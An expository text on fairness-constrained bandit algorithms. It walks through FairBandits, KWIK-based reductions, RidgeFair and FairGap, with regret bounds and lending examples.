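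The two guarantees therefore differ by a factor of k. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) shows that without a fairness rule, regret of order √(kT) is unavoidable in the worst case, and that UCB comes within a logarithmic factor of it. The MOSS algorithm removes the logarithmic factor. According to *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025), it does so by reducing the exploration bonus for arms it has already tried many times.

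For a million rounds and ten arms, √(kT) is about 3,200 and √(k³T) is about 32,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Since 32,000 is about 3 percent of all rounds, a fair lender with ten categories can still do well. With a hundred arms, √(kT) rises to 10,000, but √(k³T) reaches a million. That bound guarantees nothing, because it allows the lender to lose one repayment in every round. The fair bound is informative only when T is well above k³, while the UCB bound is informative when T is well above k.

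The extra factor of k would be much smaller if chances could fall slightly from one link of the chain to the next. Kontalexi studies a version of the rule in which a worse arm's chance may exceed a better one's by up to ε, and replaces the factor of k with √(1/ε) whenever that is smaller. With a hundred arms and ε = 0.01, the factor falls from 100 to 10.

### Why no fair algorithm can avoid the cost

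Joseph and colleagues show that fair algorithms cannot always avoid this long wait. They construct cases in which every fair algorithm loses a constant amount of reward per round for at least on the order of k³ ln(1/δ) rounds. They describe the construction as the "worst of both worlds" because the merits are close enough together that the chain holds for a long time, yet spread out enough that the lottery loses a lot of reward.

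Joseph and colleagues give arm i a merit of either 1/3 + i/(3k) or 1/3 + (i+1)/(3k), each with probability one half and independently of the other arms. With ten arms (k = 10), arm 1 has a merit of 0.367 or 0.400, arm 2 has 0.400 or 0.433, and so on up to arm 10, with 0.667 or 0.700. Each arm shares one possible value with the next, and both have this value with probability 1/4, so any two neighbours may be equally good. But merits range from about one third to two thirds across all the arms, so a learner who chooses among them uniformly at random loses about 0.15 repayments per round.

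The merits are random only for the sake of the proof. An algorithm that does badly on average over all the coin tosses must do badly for at least one particular set of merits.

#### Redrawing the merits

The main difficulty is that δ-fairness is defined for fixed merits, while the proof needs to establish what a fair algorithm may do after it has seen certain rewards, when the merits are still uncertain. Joseph and colleagues connect the two with a thought experiment.

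Suppose someone draws the merits at random and keeps them hidden while the algorithm runs and collects rewards. Afterwards, the person replaces them with new merits drawn from the posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible merit given the rewards. An observer who is then shown the rewards and the current merits cannot tell whether the merits were replaced, because every combination of merits and rewards is exactly as likely as before.

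For example, suppose there is a single arm whose merit is 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, and the lender makes one loan. The probability that the merit is 0.6 and the borrower repays is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. In the version with the exchange, the borrower repays with probability 0.5, and after a repayment the posterior probability that the merit is 0.6 is 60 percent. The probability that the borrower repays and the redrawn merit is 0.6 is therefore also 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

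A fair algorithm breaks the rule with probability at most δ for any fixed merits, so the same bound holds when the merits are random. By the thought experiment, it also holds if we judge the algorithm's choices by the redrawn merits. This means that the posterior probability that the algorithm has been unfair, given the rewards, averages at most δ across runs, so it is less than 2δ in at least half of them.

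In those runs, the algorithm cannot have given two neighbouring arms different chances while the probability that they are equally good was still above 2δ. That probability is the product of the lower arm's probability of having the shared value and the upper arm's probability of having it. If both are above √(2δ), the product is above 2δ. The algorithm must therefore give all neighbours, and hence all k arms, the same chance until it has identified the merit of some arm with a certainty of at least 1 − √(2δ), or about 96 percent for δ = 0.001. The argument uses only the ban on treating equally good arms differently, so it also applies to the weaker rule that contains only this ban.

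#### Counting the observations

To reach this certainty about one arm, the learner must distinguish between two possible merits that differ by 1/(3k). An average of n observations has a typical error of about 0.5/√n, which falls below 1/(3k) only when n is at least on the order of k². Because the required certainty depends on δ, the learner needs on the order of k² ln(1/δ) observations.

The proof uses the odds of the higher merit against the lower. If there are k arms and the lower merit is p, each repayment multiplies these odds by 1 + 1/(3kp), and each default multiplies them by 1 − 1/(3k(1−p)). With ten arms and p = 0.5, a repayment raises the odds by 6.7 percent and a default lowers them by the same percentage. The two almost cancel, so even if the higher merit is the true one, the odds take about 1,300 observations to reach 19 to 1. With a hundred arms, each observation changes the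 odds by only 0.67 percent, and reaching 19 to 1 takes about 130,000 observations.

A fair algorithm must spread its choices over all k arms, so it cannot speed this up by concentrating on one. Collecting k² ln(1/δ) observations of one arm therefore takes about k times as many rounds, on the order of k³ ln(1/δ). Throughout these rounds, the algorithm chooses by lottery and earns less on average than it would by always choosing the best arm.

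The lower bound matches the upper bound in its dependence on k. FairBandits needs about k³ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, before its average regret per round falls below a constant, and no fair algorithm can guarantee this sooner. Narrower confidence intervals or a better way of drawing lots could reduce the constants, but not the power of k. The dependence on T is also close to the best possible, since even learners without a fairness rule incur regret of order √T in the worst case.

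### Ten arms and a hundred

The order k³ alone gives a thousand rounds for ten arms and a million for a hundred, but it leaves out the constants and logarithms, which are large here. We can see their effect by applying FairBandits to the merits from the lower bound, with δ = 0.05 and, as before, averages equal to the true merits. The widest gap between neighbours is then 2/(3k), and the first arms drop out when the margin has shrunk to half that gap.

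| | 10 arms | 100 arms |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between an arm's two possible merits | 0.033 | 0.0033 |
| Loans per category before anyone drops out | 12,400 | 1.9 million |
| Rounds before anyone drops out | 124,000 | 190 million |
| Expected repayments lost until then | 19,000 | 31 million |

A lender that makes a thousand loans a day would draw lots among all ten categories for about four months, a noticeable but bearable loss for the sake of fairness. With a hundred categories, it would draw lots for more than 500 years, so in practice it would never use what it learns. For comparison, with ten categories whose merits are evenly spaced over the same range, UCB1 would lose only about 1,350 repayments in the first 124,000 rounds.

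The lender decides how many categories there are, so it could keep k small by merging some. But it would then treat everyone in a merged category alike, even if some were much more likely to repay than others, and the algorithm could never detect the difference.

### What gaps between the arms would change

The bounds above hold for any merits, including very unfavourable ones, but many real problems are easier. If two arms differ in merit by Δ, their intervals separate when the margin falls below Δ/2, which takes about 2L/Δ² observations of each arm. For a gap of 0.2, this is 50L, or about a thousand in the four-category example. A gap of 0.02 would take at least a hundred times as many.

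A clear gap just below the best arms matters most for the lender. If one category has a merit of 0.8 and the others 0.5 or less, FairBandits needs about 22L observations of each arm before it can settle on the best one, however close together the others are. This takes about 4,700 rounds with ten categories and 58,000 with a hundred. The time grows roughly in proportion to k rather than k³, so the second lender would finish in two months instead of five centuries.

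Assuming only that all the arms differ would not help much. Merits lie between 0 and 1, so among a hundred arms at least two are always within about 0.01 of each other. If k arms are spread evenly over this range, the gaps are about 1/k, and separating the arms again takes on the order of k³ rounds.

With a fixed gap below the best arm, the regret also grows with the logarithm of T instead of its square root. Once the learner has dropped every inferior arm, it incurs no more regret as long as its intervals were correct, so T affects the regret only through δ, which has to be smaller for longer runs. Learners without a fairness rule benefit in the same way. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that the regret of MOSS is at most of the order (k/Δ) ln(TΔ²/k) when the best arm leads by Δ. Joseph and colleagues say they could have stated a logarithmic bound too, but preferred to make no assumptions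 about gaps because the extra regret from their rule appears in the dependence on the number of arms.

The lender does not have to know the gaps in advance, because FairBandits ends the lottery as soon as it has enough data. Larger gaps therefore make the lottery shorter. But the lender cannot tell beforehand whether it will last weeks or centuries.

Researchers still use chaining for more complicated problems, where fairness can add little regret under favourable conditions. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, consider a fixed set of arms whose merits depend on a context drawn at random in each round, such as a video platform choosing which creator to show to the next viewer. The best arm changes with the context, and the fairness rule must hold for every possible context at once. When merit is a linear function of the context,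 they prove that the rule raises the best achievable regret from the order of log T to log² T. The extra factor arises because a fair learner has to keep drawing lots in contexts where the order of the arms is still unclear. These rates describe how regret grows over time for a given number of arms, so they do not contradict the k³ bound. They show that the wait can be short when the learner rarely faces arms with nearly equal merits.

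## Which prediction problems can be learned fairly

FairBandits chooses among the same k categories repeatedly, until their confidence intervals are narrow enough to compare, but most lenders face a new person each time. Suppose one applicant from each of k groups competes for a loan in every round, and the lender has to predict their merits from features such as income and employment history. Each group has its own unknown function f that maps features to merit. The lender knows only the type of function, such as linear. To follow the rule, the lender needs a confidence interval for each applicant's merit, even when it has never seen that combination of features.

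Joseph and colleagues proved that a fair lender can learn some kinds of function in a moderate number of rounds but needs an enormous number to learn others. The difference depends on KWIK learnability, a property researchers had already defined for reinforcement learning.

### Learners that may answer "I don't know"

KWIK stands for "Knows What It Knows". Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, describe a learner that receives a sequence of inputs and responds to each with either a number or "I don't know". For a chosen accuracy ε and failure probability δ, two things must hold in a whole run with probability at least 1 − δ:

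- every number is within ε of the true value f(x), and
- the learner answers "I don't know" at most m(ε, δ) times, however long the run is.

The limit m(ε, δ) is the *KWIK bound*. After an "I don't know", the learner observes an outcome whose average is f(x), such as a repayment or a default. The guarantee must hold even if an adversary picks the inputs, so it does not depend on future applicants resembling past ones. A lender needs such a guarantee because its own decisions affect which outcomes it sees.

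If there are no features, the task is to estimate the bias of a coin. The Chernoff–Hoeffding bound then gives a sample size of m = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), which is 185 observations for an accuracy ε of 0.1 and a failure probability δ of 5 percent.

When cases are described by features, a learner can sometimes predict a new case with certainty. In an example by Li and colleagues, an agent looks for the lowest-cost route through a network, where the cost of each step is a weighted sum of three features and the weights are unknown. The agent has seen that a step with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) costs 1. By subtraction, (0, 1, 1) must cost 2. But (0, 0, 1) could cost anything, so a KWIK learner outputs "I don't know". Ordinary regression would guess instead. If it guessed a weight of 1 for every feature, it would estimate the cost of the best route as 14 when it is really 12, and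 the agent would forever take a route that costs 13.

Without noise, a learner needs to answer "I don't know" at most d times when learning a linear function of d features, since each such answer adds a direction that the earlier data did not cover. With noise, the learner must average many outcomes, and Li and colleagues cite a KWIK bound from Strehl and Littman on the order of d³/ε⁴.

### From a KWIK learner to a fair lender

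Joseph and colleagues turn any KWIK learner into a fair algorithm, KWIKToFair.

1. Start a separate KWIK learner for each of the k groups, all with the same accuracy ε.
2. In each round, give every learner the features of its group's applicant.
3. If any learner answers "I don't know", choose one of the k applicants at random, all with the same probability.
4. Otherwise, put an interval of ±ε around each prediction. Choose at random among the applicants chained to the one with the highest prediction.
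5. If the chosen applicant's learner answered "I don't know", give it the outcome. Reset every other learner to its state before the round.

The lender may know two applicants' merits well and still be forced by step 3 to hold a lottery between them, only because it knows nothing about a third. An "I don't know" counts as an interval from 0 to 1, which overlaps every other interval and so chains all the applicants together. Unlike FairBandits, KWIKToFair never drops a group permanently, because a group whose applicant is weak today may have the best one tomorrow.

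As long as every prediction is accurate to within ε, KWIKToFair is fair for the same reason as FairBandits. Its regret has two main parts. When all the learners give predictions, the chosen applicant is at most 2kε below the best, so these rounds add at most 2kεT to the regret. Each lottery in step 3 can add as much as one repayment. A learner that outputs "I don't know" receives the outcome only if its applicant wins, which happens one time in k, so it takes about km rounds to use up its m "I don't know" answers. With k groups, there are up to about k²m such lotteries. A smaller ε makes the first part smaller and the second larger, and KWIKToFair sets ε so that the two are about equal.

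For linear functions, m is of the order d³/ε⁴. Setting kεT equal to k²d³/ε⁴ gives ε = (kd³/T)^(1/5), so the regret is of the order

T^(4/5) k^(6/5) d^(3/5),

apart from logarithmic factors and a further term of about k³. This is polynomial in the number of groups and features, which is what theorists usually mean by efficient, but it is a weak guarantee in practice. The bound falls below one repayment per round only once T exceeds k⁶d³. With ten features, that is 64,000 rounds for two groups and a billion for ten. And because the average loss shrinks like 1/T^(1/5), reducing it to a tenth takes 100,000 times as many rounds.

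Part of this regret comes from the particular learner. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (Walsh, Szita and colleagues, 2012) describes one that needs only about d/ε⁴ "I don't know" answers, again ignoring logarithms. If KWIKToFair used it, d^(3/5) in the regret would become d^(1/5), and the threshold for two groups and ten features would drop from 64,000 rounds to 640.

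Another part comes from the conversion itself, which fixes ε in advance. Without features, the same calculation gives a regret of order k^(4/3) T^(2/3). For ten arms and a million rounds, that is about 215,000, compared with 32,000 for FairBandits, whose intervals keep narrowing. Joseph and colleagues later used narrowing intervals for linear functions too, with much lower regret.

### From a fair lender to a KWIK learner

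Joseph and colleagues show that no fair algorithm can outperform KWIKToFair by more than polynomial factors. They do this with a second procedure, FairToKWIK, which turns any fair algorithm with low regret into a KWIK learner by comparing the unknown function with an arm of known value.

1. For a new input x, set up a choice between two arms. The first has the unknown merit f(x). The second has a known merit, which can take any value on a grid such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.
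2. For each grid value, compute the chances that the fair algorithm would give the two arms, without letting it learn anything from the question.
3. If the chances are equal at two or more grid values, answer "I don't know". Pick one of two such values at random and let the fair algorithm make this choice for real. If it chooses the first arm, pass on the observed outcome for x. If it chooses the second, generate a reward with the known average.
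4. Otherwise, predict the largest grid value at which the first arm still has the better chance, or 0 if there is none.

Suppose the first arm's true value is 0.37. A fair algorithm may favour the first arm only if the second is worth less than 0.37, which means 0.3 or below on the grid. It may favour the second arm only if that arm is worth 0.4 or more. As the algorithm learns, its choices could develop like this.

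| Stage | First arm favoured at | Equal chances at | Second arm favoured at | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 and 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.7 to 1 | "I don't know" |
| Later | 0 to 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.2 |
| Late | 0 to 0.3 | none | 0.4 to 1 | 0.3 |

In the last row, the advantage switches from one arm to the other between 0.3 and 0.4, so the true value must lie there. With a single tie, as in the row above, the true value lies between 0.2 and 0.4. A prediction is therefore never off by more than two grid steps, so Joseph and colleagues use a grid spacing of ε/2 to get an accuracy of ε.

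So far the argument uses only fairness. An algorithm that always tosses a coin is also fair, but it would only produce "I don't know". Requiring low regret rules it out. If the chances are equal at grid values 0.3 and 0.4, the coin toss loses an average of 0.035 repayments at 0.3 and 0.015 at 0.4, so picking one of the two values at random loses 0.025 on average. For any two tied grid values, the average loss is at least a quarter of the grid spacing g. After m "I don't know" answers, the fair algorithm has lost at least mg/4, which cannot exceed its regret bound for m rounds. If that bound grows more slowly than m, the number of such answers must stop growing.

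For linear functions, the conversion worsens the bound by only a factor of 1/ε. Putting their regret bound into this inequality gives a KWIK bound of order d³/ε⁵, compared with d³/ε⁴ for the original learner.

### Why conjunctions take exponentially long

A conjunction is a rule that joins conditions by "and". A lender might believe that people in some group repay if they are graduates *and* have never defaulted *and* have a clean driving record, but not know which of these conditions matter. With d yes-or-no features, there are 2^d conjunctions. Merit is 1 for an applicant who meets all the conditions that matter, and 0 for anyone else.

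Without the fairness rule, this problem is easy. Joseph and colleagues' ConjunctionBandit algorithm keeps a list for each group of the features that may be required, starting with every feature. If some applicants have every feature on their group's list, the algorithm chooses one of them at random. Otherwise, it chooses at random among all the applicants, and if the chosen one repays, it removes the features that person lacked from their group's list. An applicant who has every listed feature is certain to repay, so the algorithm can lose reward only in rounds where there is no such applicant. Each repayment in those rounds removes at least one of d features from one of k lists, and the chance of picking a given applicant who would repay is 1/k, so the regret is at most k²d.

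Take two groups and three features, and suppose that in both groups only a past default matters. The table shows four rounds.

| Round | Applicant from A has | Applicant from B has | ConjunctionBandit chooses | Is the round fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | degree, no default, clean record | no default, clean record | A for certain | No. Both would repay. |
| 2 | no default | no default, clean record | By lottery. B wins and repays, so the degree comes off B's list. | Yes |
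| 3 | degree, no default | no default, clean record | B for certain | No. Both would repay. |
| 4 | degree, clean record | no default, clean record | B for certain | Yes. A's applicant would default. |

If applicants like those in round 1 came every day, the algorithm would always reject B's applicant and never learn that the degree is irrelevant, but its regret would stay at zero.

A fair lender must toss a coin in round 1, because B's applicant may be just as good as A's. To see how long this can go on, suppose that repayment in group A requires all d features. In every round, group B sends an applicant with every feature, who will repay under any conjunction. Group A sends an applicant with each of the remaining combinations, fewest features first. With three features, the first applicant from A has none, the next three have one each, and the last three have two each.

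All seven would default, but the lender cannot predict this for any of them. Repayment in group A might require exactly the features that today's applicant has. This hypothesis fits all the defaults so far, because every earlier applicant from A lacked at least one of those features. Today's applicant may therefore be as good as B's, so the lender must give both the same chance. A default shows only that at least one of the missing features matters, whereas a repayment would have shown that none of them does.

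In general this lasts for 2^d − 1 rounds, with an average loss of half a repayment per round. With 20 features, it lasts about a million rounds and loses about 520,000 repayments, while ConjunctionBandit's regret with two groups never exceeds 80. Joseph and colleagues reach the same conclusion through FairToKWIK and a known lower bound for KWIK learning. They prove that, for δ below 1/(2T), any fair algorithm loses at least a quarter of a repayment per round for about 2^d rounds in the worst case.

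This example deliberately uses an order of arrival that is hard for the lender. The lender can use the same answer for all applicants with the same combination of features, so a lender who sees only a few hundred combinations in practice would need to say "I don't know" only a few hundred times. But the rule doesn't guarantee that the lender will see so few combinations.

### Choosing a model class

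The two reductions mean that good average accuracy is not enough reason to choose a model. Li and colleagues point out that a learner can learn a conjunction of d features with at most d + 1 mistakes if it is allowed to guess "no" when uncertain. A fair lender cannot guess, so it should check the KWIK bound of a model class before adopting it.

Any class that contains all conjunctions is at least as hard to learn as conjunctions. Such classes include sufficiently deep decision trees, large neural networks, and scorecards with a cut-off. A scorecard can require d features by giving one point for each and setting the cut-off at d. A linear model whose score is itself the probability of repayment does not have this difficulty.

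Even a problem with a single feature can be hard to learn fairly if there is a sharp cut-off. Suppose people repay if and only if their income exceeds some unknown amount, and applicants' incomes rise slowly towards that amount. Each applicant earns more than everyone who has defaulted so far and so might repay. The learner therefore keeps answering "I don't know" forever.

Smooth relationships are more promising. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Grande, Walsh and How, 2014) proved that Gaussian processes are KWIK-learnable. These models predict a value from similar cases and attach an uncertainty to each prediction. For example, a lender could use them with KWIKToFair to learn fairly that repayment rises with income and then levels off.

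Prior knowledge can also make a hard class manageable. When outcomes have no noise, a finite class of N functions needs at most N − 1 "I don't know" answers, because each one eliminates at least one function. The class of all conjunctions of 20 features reaches this limit, which is 1,048,575 answers. If the lender knows that at most two of the 20 features matter, only 211 conjunctions remain, and 210 answers are enough.

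All this assumes that the true function belongs to the chosen class. Suppose merit is 1 for applicants with both of two features and 0 for everyone else, and a lender fits a linear model to equal numbers of all four types. The model predicts 0.25 for an applicant with one feature and −0.25 for an applicant with none. With narrow intervals, the lender would favour the applicant with one feature, although neither would repay. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) extends the framework to functions outside the class, but finds that learning can become much slower, even in simple problems. For yes-or-no predictions, *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) shows that if the truth departs from the class in up to l cases, a learner that abstains only finitely often may have to make l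 mistakes.

In the same paper, Zhang and Chaudhuri show how to calculate the best possible KWIK bound of a class for noise-free yes-or-no predictions, a question that Li and colleagues had left open. The bound is the length of the longest sequence of cases in which the functions that fit all the earlier cases still disagree about each new one. They also report that if a learner may make q mistakes in a whole run, about (q + 1)N^(1/(q+1)) abstentions are enough for a class of N functions. For the conjunctions of 20 features, allowing one mistake reduces the number of abstentions from about a million to 2,048, and allowing three reduces it to 128. A lender could not simply adopt such a learner, though, because the learner sees the correct answer even after a mistake, whereas a lender who wrongly turns someone down never finds out and may do it again.

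Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, study whether it helps if many of the cases are a random sample. An adversary can insert as many other cases as it likes into the stream. Their method learns a very wide range of yes-or-no classes, including conjunctions, if the adversary fixes its cases in advance. The method can hold both mistakes and needless abstentions over T rounds to the order of T^(3/4), which is about 32,000 in a million rounds before other factors. That is far too many mistakes for δ-fairness. They also prove that for one very simple class, a learner whose expected number of mistakes over the whole run is below 1/32 can be forced to abstain needlessly in at least half of all rounds.

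## Scoring applicants with a linear model

KWIKToFair requires exactly one applicant from each group in every round and chooses one of them. Real lenders receive a mix of applications and may have money for several loans. In their 2018 paper, Joseph and colleagues removed both restrictions with an algorithm called RidgeFair. It scores everyone with the same linear formula, needs no group labels, and can choose one applicant, a fixed number of applicants, or everyone who qualifies.

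Each round brings up to k applicants with d features each. An applicant with the features x₁, …, x_d has the merit

β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_d x_d,

where the weights β are unknown and the same for everyone. Rewards now lie between −1 and 1, so merit can be negative, which means that the lender should expect to lose money on the loan.

The fairness rule covers every pair of applicants, so it covers every pair from different groups, however someone later defines the groups. A lender can choose a narrower version that compares only applicants from different groups, or one that protects only members of a particular group against less qualified outsiders. RidgeFair's guarantees hold for the strictest version.

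A single formula can misjudge applicants if a college degree predicts repayment well in one group and poorly in another. The lender can fix this by giving each group its own block of features, which are set to zero for everyone else. With ten groups and ten features per group, the formula has 100 weights. But the lender then needs to know which group each applicant belongs to.

### How past cases determine an interval

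RidgeFair estimates the weights by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error on earlier loans plus a penalty of γ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty makes an estimate possible even with little data, but pulls it towards zero. After ten loans to identical applicants with an average reward of 0.50, the estimate with γ = 1 is 5/11, or about 0.45.

The interval around an applicant's estimated merit has the half-width

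w(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x) · [ √( 2d ln((1 + t/γ)/δ) ) + √γ ], where V = XᵀX + γI.

Here t is the number of past cases, and X is a table with one row of features per case. The first factor is large when the past cases give little information about an applicant with features x. The second factor is the same for all applicants in a round. Its logarithmic term accounts for chance in the outcomes, and √γ accounts for the pull towards zero.

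Suppose there are two features and the lender has made 110 loans, 100 to borrowers with features (1, 0) and ten to borrowers with features (0, 1). With γ = 1, V is a diagonal matrix with entries 101 and 11. With δ = 0.05, the second factor is √(4 ln 2,220) + 1, or 6.55.

| Applicant's features | Past cases with these features | First factor | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100 | 1/√101 = 0.100 | 0.65 |
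| (0, 1) | 10 | 1/√11 = 0.302 | 1.98 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0 | 0.222 | 1.46 |

The lender has never seen anyone like the third applicant but can still compute an interval, because the other borrowers provide information about both weights. But all three intervals are very wide. Merit can only lie between −1 and 1, so a half-width of 1.98 rules out nothing. Reducing the half-width to 0.1 for both of the first two applicants would take about 6,500 past cases of each kind. The intervals are this wide because they must be correct for every applicant in every round at once, even though earlier outcomes influence whom the lender chooses next.

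### How one unusual applicant affects everyone

Like FairBandits, RidgeFair links applicants whose intervals overlap and treats chained applicants alike. But while all active arms in FairBandits have intervals of about the same width, the widths in RidgeFair can differ enormously within a round, and a single very wide interval can chain all the applicants.

Suppose the lender now has 10,000 past cases with the features (1, 0) and still only ten with (0, 1). Three people apply for one loan. Anna has the features (1, 0) and a merit of 0.8, Carl has (0.25, 0) and 0.2, and Ben has (0, 1) and 0.5. If the estimates are exact, Anna's interval runs from 0.72 to 0.88 and Carl's from 0.18 to 0.22. Without Ben, Anna would certainly get the loan. But Ben's interval has a half-width of 2.41, larger than before because the logarithmic term has grown with the total number of cases. His interval covers both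 of the others, so each applicant has a one-in-three chance.

The lottery lowers the lender's expected reward by 0.3 each time such a trio applies. Carl stays in the lottery until Ben's interval no longer touches Carl's, which takes about 800 more loans to people like Ben. Ben wins about one draw in three, so this takes about 2,400 such rounds. If people like Ben rarely apply, the lotteries may still be happening years later.

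### One place, several places or no limit

With a fixed number of places, RidgeFair starts with the chain that contains the highest upper end. If there are enough places, it accepts everyone in that chain and moves on to the next. If a chain has more people than there are places left, RidgeFair fills those places by lottery within the chain. With no limit on places, it accepts everyone chained to an applicant whose upper end is above zero.

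| Applicant | Interval | Chance with one place | Chance with three places | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 to 0.90 | 1/2 | 1 | Accepted |
| B | 0.60 to 0.80 | 1/2 | 1 | Accepted |
| C | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0 | 1/2 | Accepted |
| D | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0 | 1/2 | Accepted |
| E | −0.10 to 0.05 | 0 | 0 | Accepted |
| F | −0.30 to −0.05 | 0 | 0 | Accepted |
| G | −0.60 to −0.40 | 0 | 0 | Rejected |

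The last column includes F, although F's whole interval lies below zero. E may be profitable, so the algorithm accepts E, and F may be as good as E, so it has to accept F too. In return, the lender accepts every applicant with positive merit, with high probability. No lottery is necessary in this case, and as long as the intervals are correct, the lender never rejects an applicant while giving a loan to one with lower merit.

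### What RidgeFair costs

If the lender chooses j applicants per round, the regret is on the order of dkj√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. With no limit on places, j can be as large as k. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, the longer version of the 2018 paper, contains the full derivation. The derivation for a single place is as follows.

1. If the intervals are correct, the chosen applicant's merit falls short of the best by at most the sum of the widths of all the intervals in the chain.
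2. The lottery gives everyone in the chain the same chance. The sum of the widths is therefore at most k times the expected width of the chosen applicant's interval.
3. Each choice of an applicant with a wide interval yields data that narrow the intervals of similar people. Over the whole run, the squares of the first factor in the formula, taken for the chosen applicants, add up to at most 2d ln(1 + T/(dγ)).
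4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, T numbers whose squares add up to S have a sum of at most √(TS). The first factors therefore add up to the order of √(dT). The second factor is of order √d, and step 2 contributes k, so the total is of order dk√T.

In step 2, Ben's wide interval makes the round expensive, but the lottery gives him a fair chance of being the applicant the lender learns from.

With several places to fill, RidgeFair chooses as many people from each chain as a lender who knew all the merits would. We can therefore pair each person it chooses with someone from the same chain whom that lender would choose. The loss on each pair is bounded as before, so the bound on the total loss for m places is at most m times the bound for one.

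This is a large improvement on KWIKToFair. To compare the two, we have to give each of the k groups its own block of features, which changes the bound from dk√T to dk²√T. With two groups and ten features each, the bound becomes informative after 1,600 rounds instead of 64,000. With ten groups, it takes a million rounds instead of a billion. Reducing the average loss to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds, compared with 100,000 times as many for KWIKToFair.

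These figures leave out constants and logarithms. With two features, ten applicants, δ = 0.05 and the constants from the proof, the bound for a million rounds is about 1.3 million. The worst possible loss over those rounds is 2 million, so the theorem guarantees little even after that many decisions.

### Whom an ordinary UCB algorithm passes over

The longer version also reports the simulations that Joseph and colleagues used to argue that the problem matters. The simulations, from 2016 to 2018, use invented data, so they show how unfairness arises but not how common it is in lending.

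In the first, mentioned earlier, a UCB algorithm that accepts everyone with an upper bound above zero passed over nearly 400 people in rounds in which it chose someone of lower merit. This figure is an average over 100 runs, with features and weights drawn at random between −1 and 1 and normally distributed noise in the rewards. A fair version of the algorithm behaved as the theory predicts.

UCB rejects only applicants with negative merit as long as its confidence intervals are correct, so these people were generally not good applicants. Their complaint is that the lender rejected them but made a worse loan to someone else.

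The second simulation has two populations and covers the first 25 rounds, with results averaged over 1,000 runs. Merit equals the first of two features and the second is irrelevant, but the algorithm doesn't know this. Between 80 and 95 percent of applicants come from the majority, whose two features are always equal. In the minority, the features are independent. Members of the majority were significantly more likely to be mistreated.

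This is because the algorithm has more data on the majority. Suppose it has data on 100 majority and ten minority applicants with evenly spread features, and its estimates are exact. We can compare two new applicants using ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | Features | Merit | Interval | UCB's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority applicant | (−0.3, −0.3) | −0.3 | −0.40 to −0.20 | Reject |
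| Minority applicant | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | −1.26 to 0.26 | Accept |

In the many majority cases, both features rise or fall together. These cases are enough to judge another majority applicant, but they give no information about an applicant for whom one feature rises as the other falls. The minority applicant's wide interval extends above zero, so UCB accepts that applicant, who is the worse of the two. A fair algorithm using the same intervals would link the two applicants and accept both, at an additional expected loss of 0.3.

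*Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* concedes that mistreating a majority may seem less obviously unfair than mistreating a minority. But the larger group in the data is not always the more privileged one. In criminal sentencing, for example, a group that has suffered discrimination may make up most of the cases.

### Choosing from a continuous set

RidgeFair's regret grows with the number of applicants per round, so its guarantee is useless when there are infinitely many options. A lender has infinitely many options when it can offer any combination of loan amount and term within certain limits. Joseph and colleagues designed a second algorithm, FairGap, for convex sets of options, which have no holes or dents.

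If merit is linear, some extreme point of the set (a point, such as a corner, that doesn't lie between two others in the set) is always best. FairGap uses this fact to avoid computing infinitely many intervals.

1. Begin with a number of rounds in which every point of the set is equally likely.
2. Estimate the weights and find the two extreme points with the highest estimated merit.
3. If their intervals do not overlap, choose the better one.
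4. Otherwise, choose a point uniformly at random from the whole set.

A lottery between the two leading corners would be less wasteful but unfair, because it would exclude points next to the best corner that are better than the other corner. Excluding only the points that look bad would also be unfair, because merit changes gradually across the set and any dividing line would separate some points whose order is uncertain.

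FairGap's regret depends on the *gap*, the smallest difference in merit between the best extreme point and any other extreme point across all rounds. The regret is at most of the order log T/gap², times constants that depend on the size of the set, the noise and how much the random choices reveal. The bound doesn't include the number of options, so it can also help when a round offers a very large but finite number of them.

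Suppose the lender may set each of two features anywhere between −1 and 1, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.05. The best corner is (1, 1), with a merit of 0.65, and the second best is (1, −1), with 0.55, so the gap is 0.1. A learner without a fairness rule could choose between these two corners while it learns, and would lose at most 0.1 per round. FairGap draws at random from the whole square, where the average merit is zero, so it loses 0.65 per round on average. This lottery can last longer when the second feature matters less. If the second weight were 0.025, the gap would be half as large and the lottery could last four times as long.

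#### Why a small gap must be expensive

Some dependence on the gap is unavoidable. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* proves this for the same square, with a first weight of 1 and a second weight between −ε and ε. The noise is uniform between −1 and 1, so an observation is informative about the second weight only if the reward is extreme, which happens with probability at most 2ε. The learner therefore typically learns nothing new about that weight for on the order of 1/ε rounds.

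Let ε = 0.01. Until there is new information, points with the same first feature must have equal chances, because the second weight is as likely to be positive as negative. The points (1, −1) and (0.995, 0) must also have equal chances, because (0.995, 0) is better if the second weight is above 0.005. The probability of this is one quarter, which is too high for a fair learner to favor (1, −1). From (0.995, 0) we can move down to (0.995, −1), which has the same first feature, and repeat the step to the left. After 400 such steps we reach the opposite side of the square, so all its points are chained together.

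The learner must therefore choose uniformly and lose a constant amount per round, for a total loss on the order of 1/gap, which is less than FairGap's 1/gap². Part of the difference probably comes from the uniform noise, which makes small effects unusually easy to detect. With normally distributed noise, a learner needs on the order of 1/ε² observations to find the sign of a weight of size ε.

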